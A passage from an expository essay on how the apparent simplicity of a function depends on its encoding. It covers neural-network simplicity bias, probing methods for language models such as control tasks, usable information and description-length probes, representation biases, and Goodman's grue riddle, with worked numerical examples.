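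A warp that stretches some parts of the axis more than others, such as a logarithm, changes the frequencies of every function. Along a single axis it can't add or remove rises and falls, so the contrast between ReLU and tanh with large weights would probably remain after a moderate warp. Folding the axis can add rises and falls. If each item u between −1 and 1 has the code (u, sin 20πu), the codes are distinct, but the output of a random ReLU network will typically depend on both numbers and so oscillate ten times per unit of u. The network is still biased towards slow functions of its input, but these are typically fast functions of u.

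The second study measures *total variation* instead of frequency. It draws a straight line between two training items, evaluates the network at evenly spaced points along it, adds up the absolute changes in the output, and averages over many pairs. Rescaling, shifting or rotating the inputs keeps the lines straight and the points evenly spaced, so it doesn't change a given function's score. With a single input, taking the logarithm doesn't change the score either, because the path still passes through the same values in the same order. With two or more inputs, a logarithm bends the path, so it passes through different combinations of values and the score can change.

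Folding greatly changes total variation. For the square wave with ten cycles and labels of ±1, the label changes 6.65 times on average between two random values of x, and each change adds 2, so the total variation is 13.3. When the input is the pair (cos 20πx, sin 20πx), the line between two points on the circle crosses the threshold once for half of all pairs and never for the rest, so the total variation is 1.

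*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* fits activation functions to each task and compares them with ReLU. For classifying small images of digits, clothing and other objects, the fitted activations were hardly better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. When the same networks had to output the digit as a number instead of a class, accuracy was lower, and the fitted activations clearly helped by making the networks learn functions with higher total variation. The images were the same in both tasks, so the difference comes from the encoding of the *output*. How close digits are in value matters only when predicting a number, and digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8, can be far apart in value.

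The best level of complexity varied across the 16 tables. The researchers also fitted a separate function to each input column, which the network applies first. Each function starts as the identity, and training turns it into a warp of the column's axis. The versions with these input functions performed best, sometimes better than trees. The conclusion that simplicity bias hurts on tables therefore applies to the columns as recorded. If a column numbers the days of the week from 1 to 7, the function "Tuesday or Thursday" needs four thresholds, but after a warp that raises 2 and 4 above the other days, it needs one.

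## Complexity measured in a network's learned features

Teney and colleagues used fitted input functions on tables, and each function warped a single column. A hidden layer similarly transforms a whole item, turning it into a vector of unit outputs. If no connections skip the layer, the rest of the network receives only that vector. A task that is hard to solve from the raw inputs may need only a weighted sum of these outputs.

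For example, the mild seasons under encoding B are those whose two bits agree, and no single threshold on a weighted sum of the bits can separate them from the other seasons. Suppose a network has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(b₁ + b₂) and h₂ = ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1).

| Season | Encoding B | (h₁, h₂) | 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 00 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Summer | 01 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Autumn | 11 | (2, 1) | 1 |
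| Winter | 10 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The last column is the label, so the function is linear in the hidden units. Summer and winter share a hidden vector, so this layer is not strictly an encoding, but adding a third unit that copies b₁ would make the vectors distinct. The learned vectors that place numbers on a circle similarly make modular addition easier.

### Probing

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a label from a network's hidden vectors while the network's own weights stay fixed. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer above the word embeddings tagged 97.2% of words correctly.

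This accuracy could mean that ELMo arranges words by part of speech, or that the probe itself learned the task from vectors that merely identify the words. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information.

### A one-to-one encoding adds no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this remark into an objection to probing. They take the purpose of a probe to be measuring the *mutual information* between the labels T and the hidden vectors R,

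I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify a label, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows the vector. A probe's average loss can never be below H(T | R), and a better probe comes closer to it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, and they see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a layer that encodes it.

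Their main result follows from the *data-processing inequality*, by which no computation on data can increase the data's information about something else. Let T be the parts of speech, S a sentence, and BERT(S) the vectors that Google's language model BERT computes from S. The inequality gives I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). If no two sentences produce the same vectors, S can in principle be computed from BERT(S), so the inequality also gives I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S). BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain sentence.

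The same argument applies to every re-encoding in the earlier sections. The season labels carry one bit under both encoding A and encoding B, and the presses determine the parity as completely as the lamp states do. Mutual information is therefore the same under each encoding, so it cannot measure whether one encoding makes a task easier.

Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements show how much ease matters. For 11 languages, they estimated how many bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after a probe had read the word's BERT, fastText or one-hot vector. The BERT vector depends on the sentence, while the other two depend only on the word. The one-hot vector fed a trainable lookup table.

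| Language | Training words | No input | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

If fastText gives every word its own vector, replacing those vectors with one-hot codes only re-encodes the words, so the true uncertainty stays the same. Yet the Tamil estimate more than triples, probably because a one-hot code gives a probe no basis for a prediction about a word outside the training set, while fastText builds vectors partly from spelling. BERT's vectors determine the word, so in theory they can never do worse than fastText, but in Turkish and Tamil they did. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set and conclude that future work should define *ease of extraction* more rigorously.

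### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a partial answer. In a *control task*, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as real parts of speech, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only memorise the tag for each word. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

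The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP's extra 0.1 points on real tags may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. With a hidden layer of only 10 units, the MLP scored 97.2% on real tags and 80.6% on random ones.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which helps it on both tasks.

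Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible predictor for a control task is a lookup table of words, so maximising selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. It was the worst probe tested by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a layer cannot encode random tags. Any layer that identifies a word contains everything needed to predict that word's random tag.

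Higher accuracy on real tags than on random ones still shows that the layer gives similar vectors to words with the same part of speech. If words had one-hot codes, renaming them would make no difference to the probe, so real tags would be no easier to learn than random ones with the same frequencies. The size of the accuracy gap, however, depends on the probe.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

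Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They fix a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear models, and replace each entropy by the lowest average loss that a predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y),

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

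Here f[x](y) is the probability the predictor f assigns to the label y given x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without x. The class V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, which ensures that I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information.

Let V be the predictors that turn a weighted sum of the season's two bits, plus a constant, into a probability. Under encoding A, a large weight on the second bit brings the loss as close to 0 as desired, so the usable information is 1 bit. Under encoding B, the weighted sums for the two mild seasons always add up to the same total as those for the other two. The best predictor therefore assigns probability ½ to every season, and the usable information is 0. Adding the two hidden units from the table above brings the usable information back to 1 bit.

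Computation can create usable information, but the data-processing inequality prevents it from creating mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message and its plain text determine each other, but a language-processing program can extract almost nothing from the encrypted version. Usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information if the class of predictors is not too complex. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a layer can contain much total information about a label but little usable information if it encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way.

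Usable information depends on the best predictor in the class, regardless of how many examples it would take to find. With one-hot codes for the 128 seven-bit strings, a linear predictor can produce any labelling, so the codes have the maximum usable information for every task. For a balanced function this is one bit, whether the function is parity or a random labelling. But a linear probe trained on one-hot codes can only guess the labels of strings outside its training set.

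### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also take the number of examples into account. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden vectors x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she must send them in as few bits as possible. A label to which a predictor gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a good predictor saves bits, but Bob does not have Alice's trained probe.

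In the *online code*, also called the prequential code, they train it together. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, from the same random starting weights, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total is

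L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where θᵢ stands for the probe's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels.

This example has 16 yes/no labels, in blocks ending at labels 2, 4, 8 and 16. The probe learns quickly from one encoding but learns nothing from another until it has seen eight labels. Each entry is the probability it assigns to each correct label in that block.

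| Labels sent | Quick encoding | Bits | Slow encoding | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | ½ | 2.00 | ½ | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 3/4 | 0.83 | ½ | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 7/8 | 0.77 | ½ | 4.00 |
| 9–16 | 15/16 | 0.74 | 15/16 | 0.74 |
| Total | | 4.35 | | 8.74 |

Both probes predict the last block equally well, so a test of final accuracy would show no difference, but their codelengths differ by a factor of two because one probe needed more examples.

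Voita and Titov applied the online code to the part-of-speech task and its control, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which does not use context. Codelengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
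| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, probably because a word's random tag, unlike its real one, never changes with context. The random tags still took nearly twice as many bits to encode. In layer 1 they took more than five times as many, although the accuracies differed by less than six percentage points.

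Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, while codelength always ranked layer 1 higher.

They also computed a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, at limited precision, along with the labels. The totals were similar to those of the earlier code, at 85,000 bits for real tags in layer 1 and 470,000 for random ones. This method removes units whose weights take more bits to send than they save on the labels. On layer 1 it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Real tags were therefore easier to learn here by both measures, the number of examples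 a probe needs and the size of the probe.

Another test replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random matrices. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, probes reached 97.8% accuracy with a codelength of 192,000 bits on the trained first layer, and 95.7% with 294,000 bits on the random one. On the embeddings alone, the codelength was 462,000 bits. Even untrained layers can shorten the codelength, partly because they mix in information about neighbouring words.

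These codelengths depend on the probe's architecture, starting weights and training procedure, which Alice and Bob agree on in advance and which are not counted in the codelength. They therefore measure how hard the labels are for one learner to learn from one encoding. The results were stable across ten probe designs, which is reassuring, but all ten were MLPs.

### Rankings that depend on the amount of data

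Codelength also depends on the number of labels sent. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with two representations for predicting the parity of a hidden subset of d bits. One is the raw bit string, and the other is a single bit that equals the parity with probability 1 − α.

When d = 20 and α = 0.1, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode from the noisy bit, however many labels there are, even for a probe given the error rate in advance. With the raw bits, a probe that solves linear equations uses one bit for each example that is linearly independent of the earlier ones and nothing for the rest, so its total never exceeds 20 bits. The noisy bit therefore gives the shorter codelength for up to about 42 labels, after which the raw bits do.

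This calculation assumes a probe that uses Gaussian elimination. A probe trained by gradient descent could fail to learn a parity of many bits, and encoding the labels from the raw bits would then still take about one bit per label. Which representation gives the shorter code depends on the amount of data and the probe's learning algorithm.

Whitney and colleagues draw a curve of the probe's expected loss against the number of training examples. Validation loss is the curve's height at one number of examples, codelength is the area under it up to that number, and mutual information depends only on its height in the limit of unlimited data. To remove the dependence on dataset size, they define *surplus description length*, the area above the lowest achievable loss:

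SDL = Σ [L(i) − H(Y | X)], summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains even when the raw input is known. In the parity example H(Y | X) is 0, so the surplus is 20 bits for the raw string and infinite for the noisy bit.

H(Y | X) is usually unknown, so Whitney and colleagues let the user replace it with a tolerance ε and count only the loss above that. They also propose the *ε sample complexity*, the number of examples needed to bring the loss down to ε. With a tolerance of half a bit, the noisy bit needs no examples, while the raw string needs about 20. The ranking no longer depends on how much data is available, but it does depend on the tolerance the user chooses.

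### Where the complexity went

All these measures score the readout, the step from hidden vector to label, and leave out the cost of producing the vector. Let e be the encoder, meaning the network up to the hidden layer, and r the readout, so that f(x) = r(e(x)). Anyone with a program for e and a program for r can compute f by running one after the other. In Kolmogorov complexity,

K(f) ≤ K(e) + K(r) + c,

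where c is a small constant for the instructions that join the programs. If f is complex and r is simple, e must be complex. For a function that needs 128 bits and a readout that needs 10, the encoder needs at least 118 − c.

An extreme encoder puts the label in front of the input, so for a seven-bit function, e(x) is f(x) followed by the seven bits of x. The encoding is one-to-one, so it leaves mutual information unchanged. The readout returns the leading bit, whether f is parity or a table of 128 coin flips. A linear probe learns this readout from a few examples, usable information is as high as it can be, and selectivity is high because the encoding does not include the random control labels. This encoder would score very well on every measure in this section that reflects ease of extraction, but in the coin-flip case it must contain the whole 128-bit table.

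The bound does not hold in reverse, because an encoder can be far more complex than a function read from it. ELMo learned from 5.5 billion words, and describing it requires either its weights or a training program with the text. Describing part of speech alone does not require all of that. The same encoder also serves many other tasks, so it would be unfair to count its full complexity toward each one. The joint description length of m tasks is at most K(e) plus the lengths of the m readouts and a small overhead, so the encoder is worth including if it shortens the descriptions of enough tasks.

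No single encoder can give every function a short readout. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ readouts have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, so a fixed one-to-one encoder can give such a readout to fewer than one in 2²⁸ of them, or about one in 270 million. When an encoder makes a task easy, either somebody fitted the encoder to that task or the task has something in common with the data that shaped the encoder. The second explanation is the interesting one for probing ELMo, since ELMo learned without part-of-speech labels.

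The boundary between encoder and readout is also a choice. Moving one layer of a network from the encoder to the readout leaves f unchanged but makes the readout more complex. A claim that a task is simple for a network should therefore name both the layer and the probe.

### Equally learned, unequally represented

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that the complexity of the functions a network learns still affects the representations in its final hidden layer, even though that layer must make every output computable with a single weighted sum.

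A four-layer MLP was trained on strings of 32 bits to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one input bit, and the hard one was the parity of four other bits. The network computed both perfectly on new strings. According to the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, the value of the easy output predicted over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the value of the hard one predicted only about 5%.

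If each feature shifts the hidden vector along one direction, a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature's shift is about three times as long. A readout for the hard feature can make up for this with weights three times as large, so both features remain exactly linearly decodable. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer for the hard feature by moving the hidden vectors much less than for the easy one. The two functions have Fourier degrees 1 and 4 in the input bits, but a linear probe with plenty of data would read both equally well.

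The order of learning is part of the cause, since the network learned the easy feature almost at once. That feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the parity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The other part is that a parity has several natural hidden representations. For two bits, a network can compute "exactly one is 1" as "at least one but not both" or as "only the first or only the second", which use different hidden units. To count every version, the researchers measured the variance explained by a one-hot code of all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits. This alone left a large gap, but the gap vanished when the network had also learned the hard feature beforehand.

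The bias is common but not universal. It also appeared in Transformers. Features present in only 10% of the training data accounted for less variance than equally hard features present in half of it. Among image networks, plain convolutional networks most strongly represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, but residual networks most strongly represented shape, the slowest to learn. Fully trained MLPs with moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard feature.

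Because of these differences, an analyst who infers a network's computation from its hidden vectors could conclude that the network computes only a simple function when it also computes a parity without error. In the 2025 follow-up, *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions of greatest variance, sorted the items by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one. Another common method compares two networks by whether they treat the same pairs of items as similar. By this test, a network trained on both features looked almost the same as one trained only on the easy feature, and networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other.

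The follow-up's extreme case is *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Patterns in the computer's internal states need not resemble the calculation at all.

Differences in variance can also affect probes that have limited data or a penalty on large weights, because reading a weakly represented feature requires larger weights. This is the hidden-layer counterpart of input feature availability. A probe's codelength could therefore be longer for the parity than for the copied bit even though both are linear, which would partly restore the ranking in the original bits.

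### Simplicity bias as compression

The online code can also measure the complexity of what a whole network learns. Marty and colleagues treat learning as a two-part code, in which a learner picks the model p with the smallest total of

L(p) + N × (average loss of p per label),

where L(p) is the cost of describing the model and N is the number of training examples. The model cost is paid once, while the loss is paid for every label. With little data a cheap, inaccurate model wins, and with more data a costly, accurate one does.

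In one set of experiments, a network classifies whether a coloured handwritten digit is at least 5. The digit's shape determines the label completely. In one setting, the colour matches the label for 75% of the images, so a model that uses only colour still needs about 0.81 bits to encode each label. If the shape model took 400 more bits to describe than the colour model, it would give a shorter total description after about 400/0.81 ≈ 490 examples.

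To estimate a model's complexity, Marty and colleagues shuffle every feature the model doesn't use, so that only colour, for example, predicts the label. They train networks on growing subsets of the data and add up the loss in excess of the final loss. This sum is the model part of Voita and Titov's online code. It is small when the network learns the model from few examples.

The framework also predicts that more data can make a network less robust. In another setting, the shape of the digit predicts the label for only 85% of the images, and a strip of pixels at the edge carries one of 100 watermark patterns. The watermark and the colour together determine the label, but a network has to memorise the patterns to use them. As predicted, networks relied on the shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more data. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed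 switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

Measuring simplicity by how fast a network learns could make the claim that networks prefer simple functions true by definition. Marty and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring each feature's complexity separately and then predicting which one the network uses when several compete, a prediction that could have been wrong. The result does not show that the preferred features are simple in any sense independent of the network. The tests used only small MLPs and artificial images, and the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

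The model costs are measured for the encoding the network received, a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel in a 32 × 32 image. Marty and colleagues note that the cost depends on the learning algorithm, which can contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task. The input encoding can also contain such knowledge, so the cost depends on it too. If every image came with an extra number indicating whether the digit was at least 5, the shape model would have a cost of only a few bits and colour would lose its advantage. Shuffling the 3,072 numbers in the same way for every image would leave every model cost unchanged, because input order makes no difference to a fully connected network of this kind. For a convolutional network, the cost of the shape model would probably rise.

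Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already absorbed bits of structure that make complex features easier to learn afterwards. A feature that is hard to learn from random weights can therefore be easy for a pretrained network given the same pixels. The later task's measured difficulty leaves out the data and computation used in pretraining to learn this structure.

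## Goodman's grue as a change of encoding

In 1946, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem that simplicity depends on encoding. He gave it its best-known form in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, where the encoding is a vocabulary and the example is the colour of emeralds.

### Green and grue

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and people expect the next one to be green too. Goodman's definition of *grue* uses a fixed future time t, such as the start of 2040. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. A thing is *bleen* if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t.

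All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so they support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The hypotheses differ on emeralds first examined after t, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. The second doesn't require any emerald to change colour, although some retellings, including *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), use a variant in which emeralds turn blue at t.

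David Hume asked in the eighteenth century what justifies any prediction from past patterns. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, separates that problem from Goodman's, which is why people accept one of two equally supported hypotheses as a legitimate conjecture and dismiss the other. Goodman calls a predicate *projectible* if people can legitimately extend it from observed cases to new ones, so the riddle is to explain why green is projectible and grue is not.

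Grue can seem artificial because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman points out that this depends on which words are basic. Suppose a community grows up with grue and bleen as its basic colour words. To define green, they have to mention t: a thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or if it is not examined before t and is bleen. Norton explains in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* (2004) that swapping green with grue and blue with bleen turns one pair of definitions into the other. For every formal property of green in one vocabulary, grue therefore has a matching property in the other.

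### The puzzle in bits

This example uses only green and blue items. Let s be 0 if someone examines an item before time t and 1 otherwise, and let c be 0 if the item is green and 1 if it is blue. Then d = c ⊕ s is 0 for grue items and 1 for bleen items.

| First examined | Colour | Ordinary code (s, c) | Grue code (s, d) | Word in the grue code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before t | Green | 00 | 00 | Grue |
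| Before t | Blue | 01 | 01 | Bleen |
| After t | Green | 10 | 11 | Bleen |
| After t | Blue | 11 | 10 | Grue |

Row by row, these are encodings A and B of the four seasons, and the new second bit is the running parity of the old pair. Applying this change twice restores the original encoding because d ⊕ s = c, so the same rule defines grue from green and green from grue.

A hypothesis about emeralds gives a colour bit for each value of s. "All emeralds are green" means c = 0 in the ordinary code and d = s in the grue code. "All emeralds are grue" means c = s in the ordinary code and d = 0 in the grue code. Each hypothesis is constant in one code and depends on s in the other. Suppose people examine eight emeralds, four before t and four after, and list them in order. The table gives the colour bits each hypothesis predicts, with their LZ complexity.

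| Hypothesis | Bits c | LZ complexity | Bits d | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 00000000 | 3 | 00001111 | 9 |
| All emeralds are grue | 00001111 | 9 | 00000000 | 3 |

Before t, observers have only the first four bits, which are 0000 under both hypotheses and in both codes.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes a widely held principle that, other things being equal, the simplest theory consistent with the data is the best. The argument that applies this principle to emeralds has four steps.

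1. "All green" and "all grue" both fit the data.
2. Among hypotheses that fit the data, prefer the simplest.
3. "All green" is simpler than "all grue".
4. So expect the next emerald to be green, even after t.

Step 3 fails because it is true under code c but false under code d, and the data do not favour either code. Step 2 may be a good rule, but nobody can apply it without first choosing a code. Calling c the natural choice assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

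Whether grue needs a longer description than green, because of the extra information about t, depends on the universal machine and the prior. *Law without law* (2017) constructs a case where that information is large. One test checks whether the last bit of a growing string is 1. A second test gives the same answer up to some length N and the opposite answer beyond it, where N is a number with high Kolmogorov complexity. The paper has a theorem that a computable test which has always given "yes" will very probably go on doing so, but the theorem applies only to sufficiently long records. An observer who has not yet reached N therefore cannot use it to choose between the tests.

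### Laws through data points

Most scientific laws relate quantities, and for these laws changing the variables is the counterpart of changing the vocabulary. Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976) discusses how a change of variables can change which of the laws that fit the data is simplest.

This can happen with ordinary units, as in the following example, which is not Priest's. A van uses 10 litres per 100 km when empty and 12.5 litres with a 500 kg load. The simplest law through two points is a straight line, which here adds 2.5 litres per 100 km for every 500 kg. A driver who records the same trips as 10 and 8 km per litre also draws a straight line, which subtracts 2 km per litre for every 500 kg. The table converts both predictions to litres per 100 km.

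| Load | Straight line in litres per 100 km | Straight line in km per litre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 10 | 10 |
| 500 kg | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 kg | 15 | 16.7 |
| 2,000 kg | 20 | 50 |

Each driver's line is straight in their own unit but curved in the other's, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either. The second line reaches 0 km per litre at 2,500 kg, so it predicts that the van cannot move at that weight. Physics gives some reason to trust the first line more, because the force needed to keep tyres rolling grows roughly in proportion to weight.

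A third measurement would decide between these two laws, but a rival can always be built to fit any finite set of measurements. Suppose that y is 1, 2 and 3 when x is 1, 2 and 3. Define a new variable

y′ = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The product is 0 at all three measured points, so y′ equals y in all the data, just as d equals c for everything examined before t. The straight line y = x predicts y = 4 at x = 4, and the straight line y′ = x predicts y = 4 + 6 = 10. The second law is the cubic y = x³ − 6x² + 12x − 6 when written in terms of y, and the first law is a cubic when written in terms of y′. Multiplying the product by (P − 4)/6 in the definition of y′ makes the line y′ = x predict any other value P at x = 4.

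A measurement of 4 at x = 4 would refute y′ = x, but someone could then include the factor (x − 4) in the product and start again. Similarly, if t passes and the new emeralds are green, someone can always redefine grue with a later t.

Counting adjustable parameters, a common measure of a law's simplicity, does not help here, because straight lines in y and straight lines in y′ both have two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, also calls the number of free parameters "a surprisingly elastic quantity". The law a/r² has one parameter and ab/r² has two, unless we count the product ab as one. Bonk argues that physical meaning should decide this, since in Newton's law of gravity a and b would be the masses of two different bodies. He also mentions two models of salmon growth that have the same two parameters but do not seem equally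 simple.

In the extreme case, a whole theory can be rewritten as a single short equation. Two laws u = 0 and v = 0 hold together exactly when u² + v² = 0, and calling the left side Ξ turns the theory into Ξ = 0. Scorzato uses this trick, which others had noted before him, as a generalisation of grue. It also defeats several standards of simplicity proposed in place of formula length. If simplicity means postulating fewer types of entity, one can define a single type that covers them all. If it means making fewer ad hoc assumptions, the theory Ξ = 0 has only one assumption, so nobody can separate the ad hoc part from the rest.

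### Checking a colour without a clock

Someone who finds an emerald in a drawer can see that it is green. To tell whether it is grue, they must also know whether anyone examined it before t. The philosopher Richard Swinburne based a reply on this difference. He called green a *qualitative* predicate and grue a *locational* one, and held that when their predictions conflict, we should project the qualitative one. The symmetry of the definitions does not affect this reply, because the difference lies in how people check the two properties. Rudolf Carnap had earlier suggested that all purely qualitative properties are projectible, but his theory required a language whose basic predicates already stood for simple properties.

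Eyes and spectrometers report c, and anyone who wants d has to look up s as well. But an engineer could build a device that reports d by connecting a spectrometer to a database of past examinations, and somebody who had only this device would need to look up s to recover c. So a fact about human eyes breaks the symmetry, and all the evidence for that fact comes from before t. The claim that eyes will respond to light in the same way after t is itself a generalisation with a grue-like rival.

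A defender of Swinburne can answer that a device whose response depends on s must contain a part that stores or detects s, and that eyes contain no such part. This is a good reason to expect eyes to keep indicating c, but it relies on knowledge of how eyes work, which people also gained by induction.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution is that green is better *entrenched* than grue. People have made a great many predictions with the word green and almost none with grue, so he considers green more projectible. He counts the predictions people actually made. Counting the ones that would have succeeded wouldn't favor either word, because every correct prediction of a green emerald would have been just as correct with the word grue.

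This solution doesn't need any formal difference between the two words. It also treats induction the way Goodman thinks we treat deduction, where we justify the rules by checking that they agree with the inferences we accept. The usual objection is that the history of a language might have gone differently, and a community that had always used grue could give the same argument for its own predictions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes Goodman's conclusion as pessimistic, because entrenchment may reflect an accident of history. Goodman could accept the objection if the aim is only to describe which predictions people count as legitimate, but entrenchment gives no reason to think that the grue community will be the one that is surprised after t.

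Bonk applies a similar idea to families of functions. In his view, scientists judge straight lines simple because they have fitted data so often, and now find sine waves simple because they work so well for electromagnetic processes. He suggests that astronomers' long preference for circles may have had the same source. It follows that any kind of function could have come to seem simple if it had succeeded often enough.

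Bonk goes further than Goodman and claims that such judgments are *evidence*, because they track past success. But wherever a straight line in y has fitted the data so far, some straight line in a variable like y′ has fitted them equally well. Past success supports y over such variables only if we count only the laws that scientists actually used, and then Bonk's account faces the same objection as Goodman's.

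### Similarity and natural selection

Around 1970, the philosopher W. V. Quine traced projectibility to similarity. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if both of those are grue, so green things form a *natural kind* and grue things do not. Humans and other animals have an inborn sense of which things are alike. Quine suggested that this sense works because of natural selection, since animals whose sense of similarity led to bad predictions tended to die before they had offspring. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* gives a similar explanation, that green things look alike to us because recognising them helped our ancestors survive.

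But t has not arrived yet, so every green thing that an ancestor recognised was also grue. An animal that sorted by grue would have eaten the same leaves and had as many offspring. Selection could still have favoured green if sorting by grue required an extra mechanism that used energy or caused errors, which seems likely. On that argument, selection depends on how hard a rule is for a body to carry out, as a network's training depends on how hard a function is to compute from its inputs. This explains why animals sort by green, but it does not show that emeralds will be green after t.

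Quine also noted that people revise their inborn sense of similarity as they learn about a subject. Natural selection explains only the inborn sense, so the revisions need another explanation.

### Natural properties

Quine's similarity depends on the creature that judges it. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever anyone thinks. Mass and electric charge are the usual examples of perfectly natural properties. On his view, simplicity has a fixed meaning because we must measure it in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties. Lewis used a trick much like Ξ = 0 to show why this restriction is necessary. If any predicate may be basic, we can pick a predicate F that applies to things exactly when the whole theory is true, and the theory shrinks to "everything is F".

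If Lewis is right, there is a correct code and the speakers of grue have the wrong one, so his view avoids the charge of arbitrariness that weakens entrenchment. But people cannot directly see which properties are natural. They infer it from which theories succeed, and theories stated in grue terms have succeeded equally well so far. Green is not perfectly natural either, since many mixtures of light look green. To show that green is more natural than grue, we would have to define both in terms of physics and compare the lengths of the definitions. The definition of grue would probably be longer, because it has to include green, blue and the date, but only in the language we have already chosen.

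### Convex regions

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, described properties with geometry instead of lists of words. In his *conceptual spaces*, each quality is an axis or a small group of axes, and distance measures dissimilarity. A natural property is a *convex* region, meaning that anything between two members also belongs to it.

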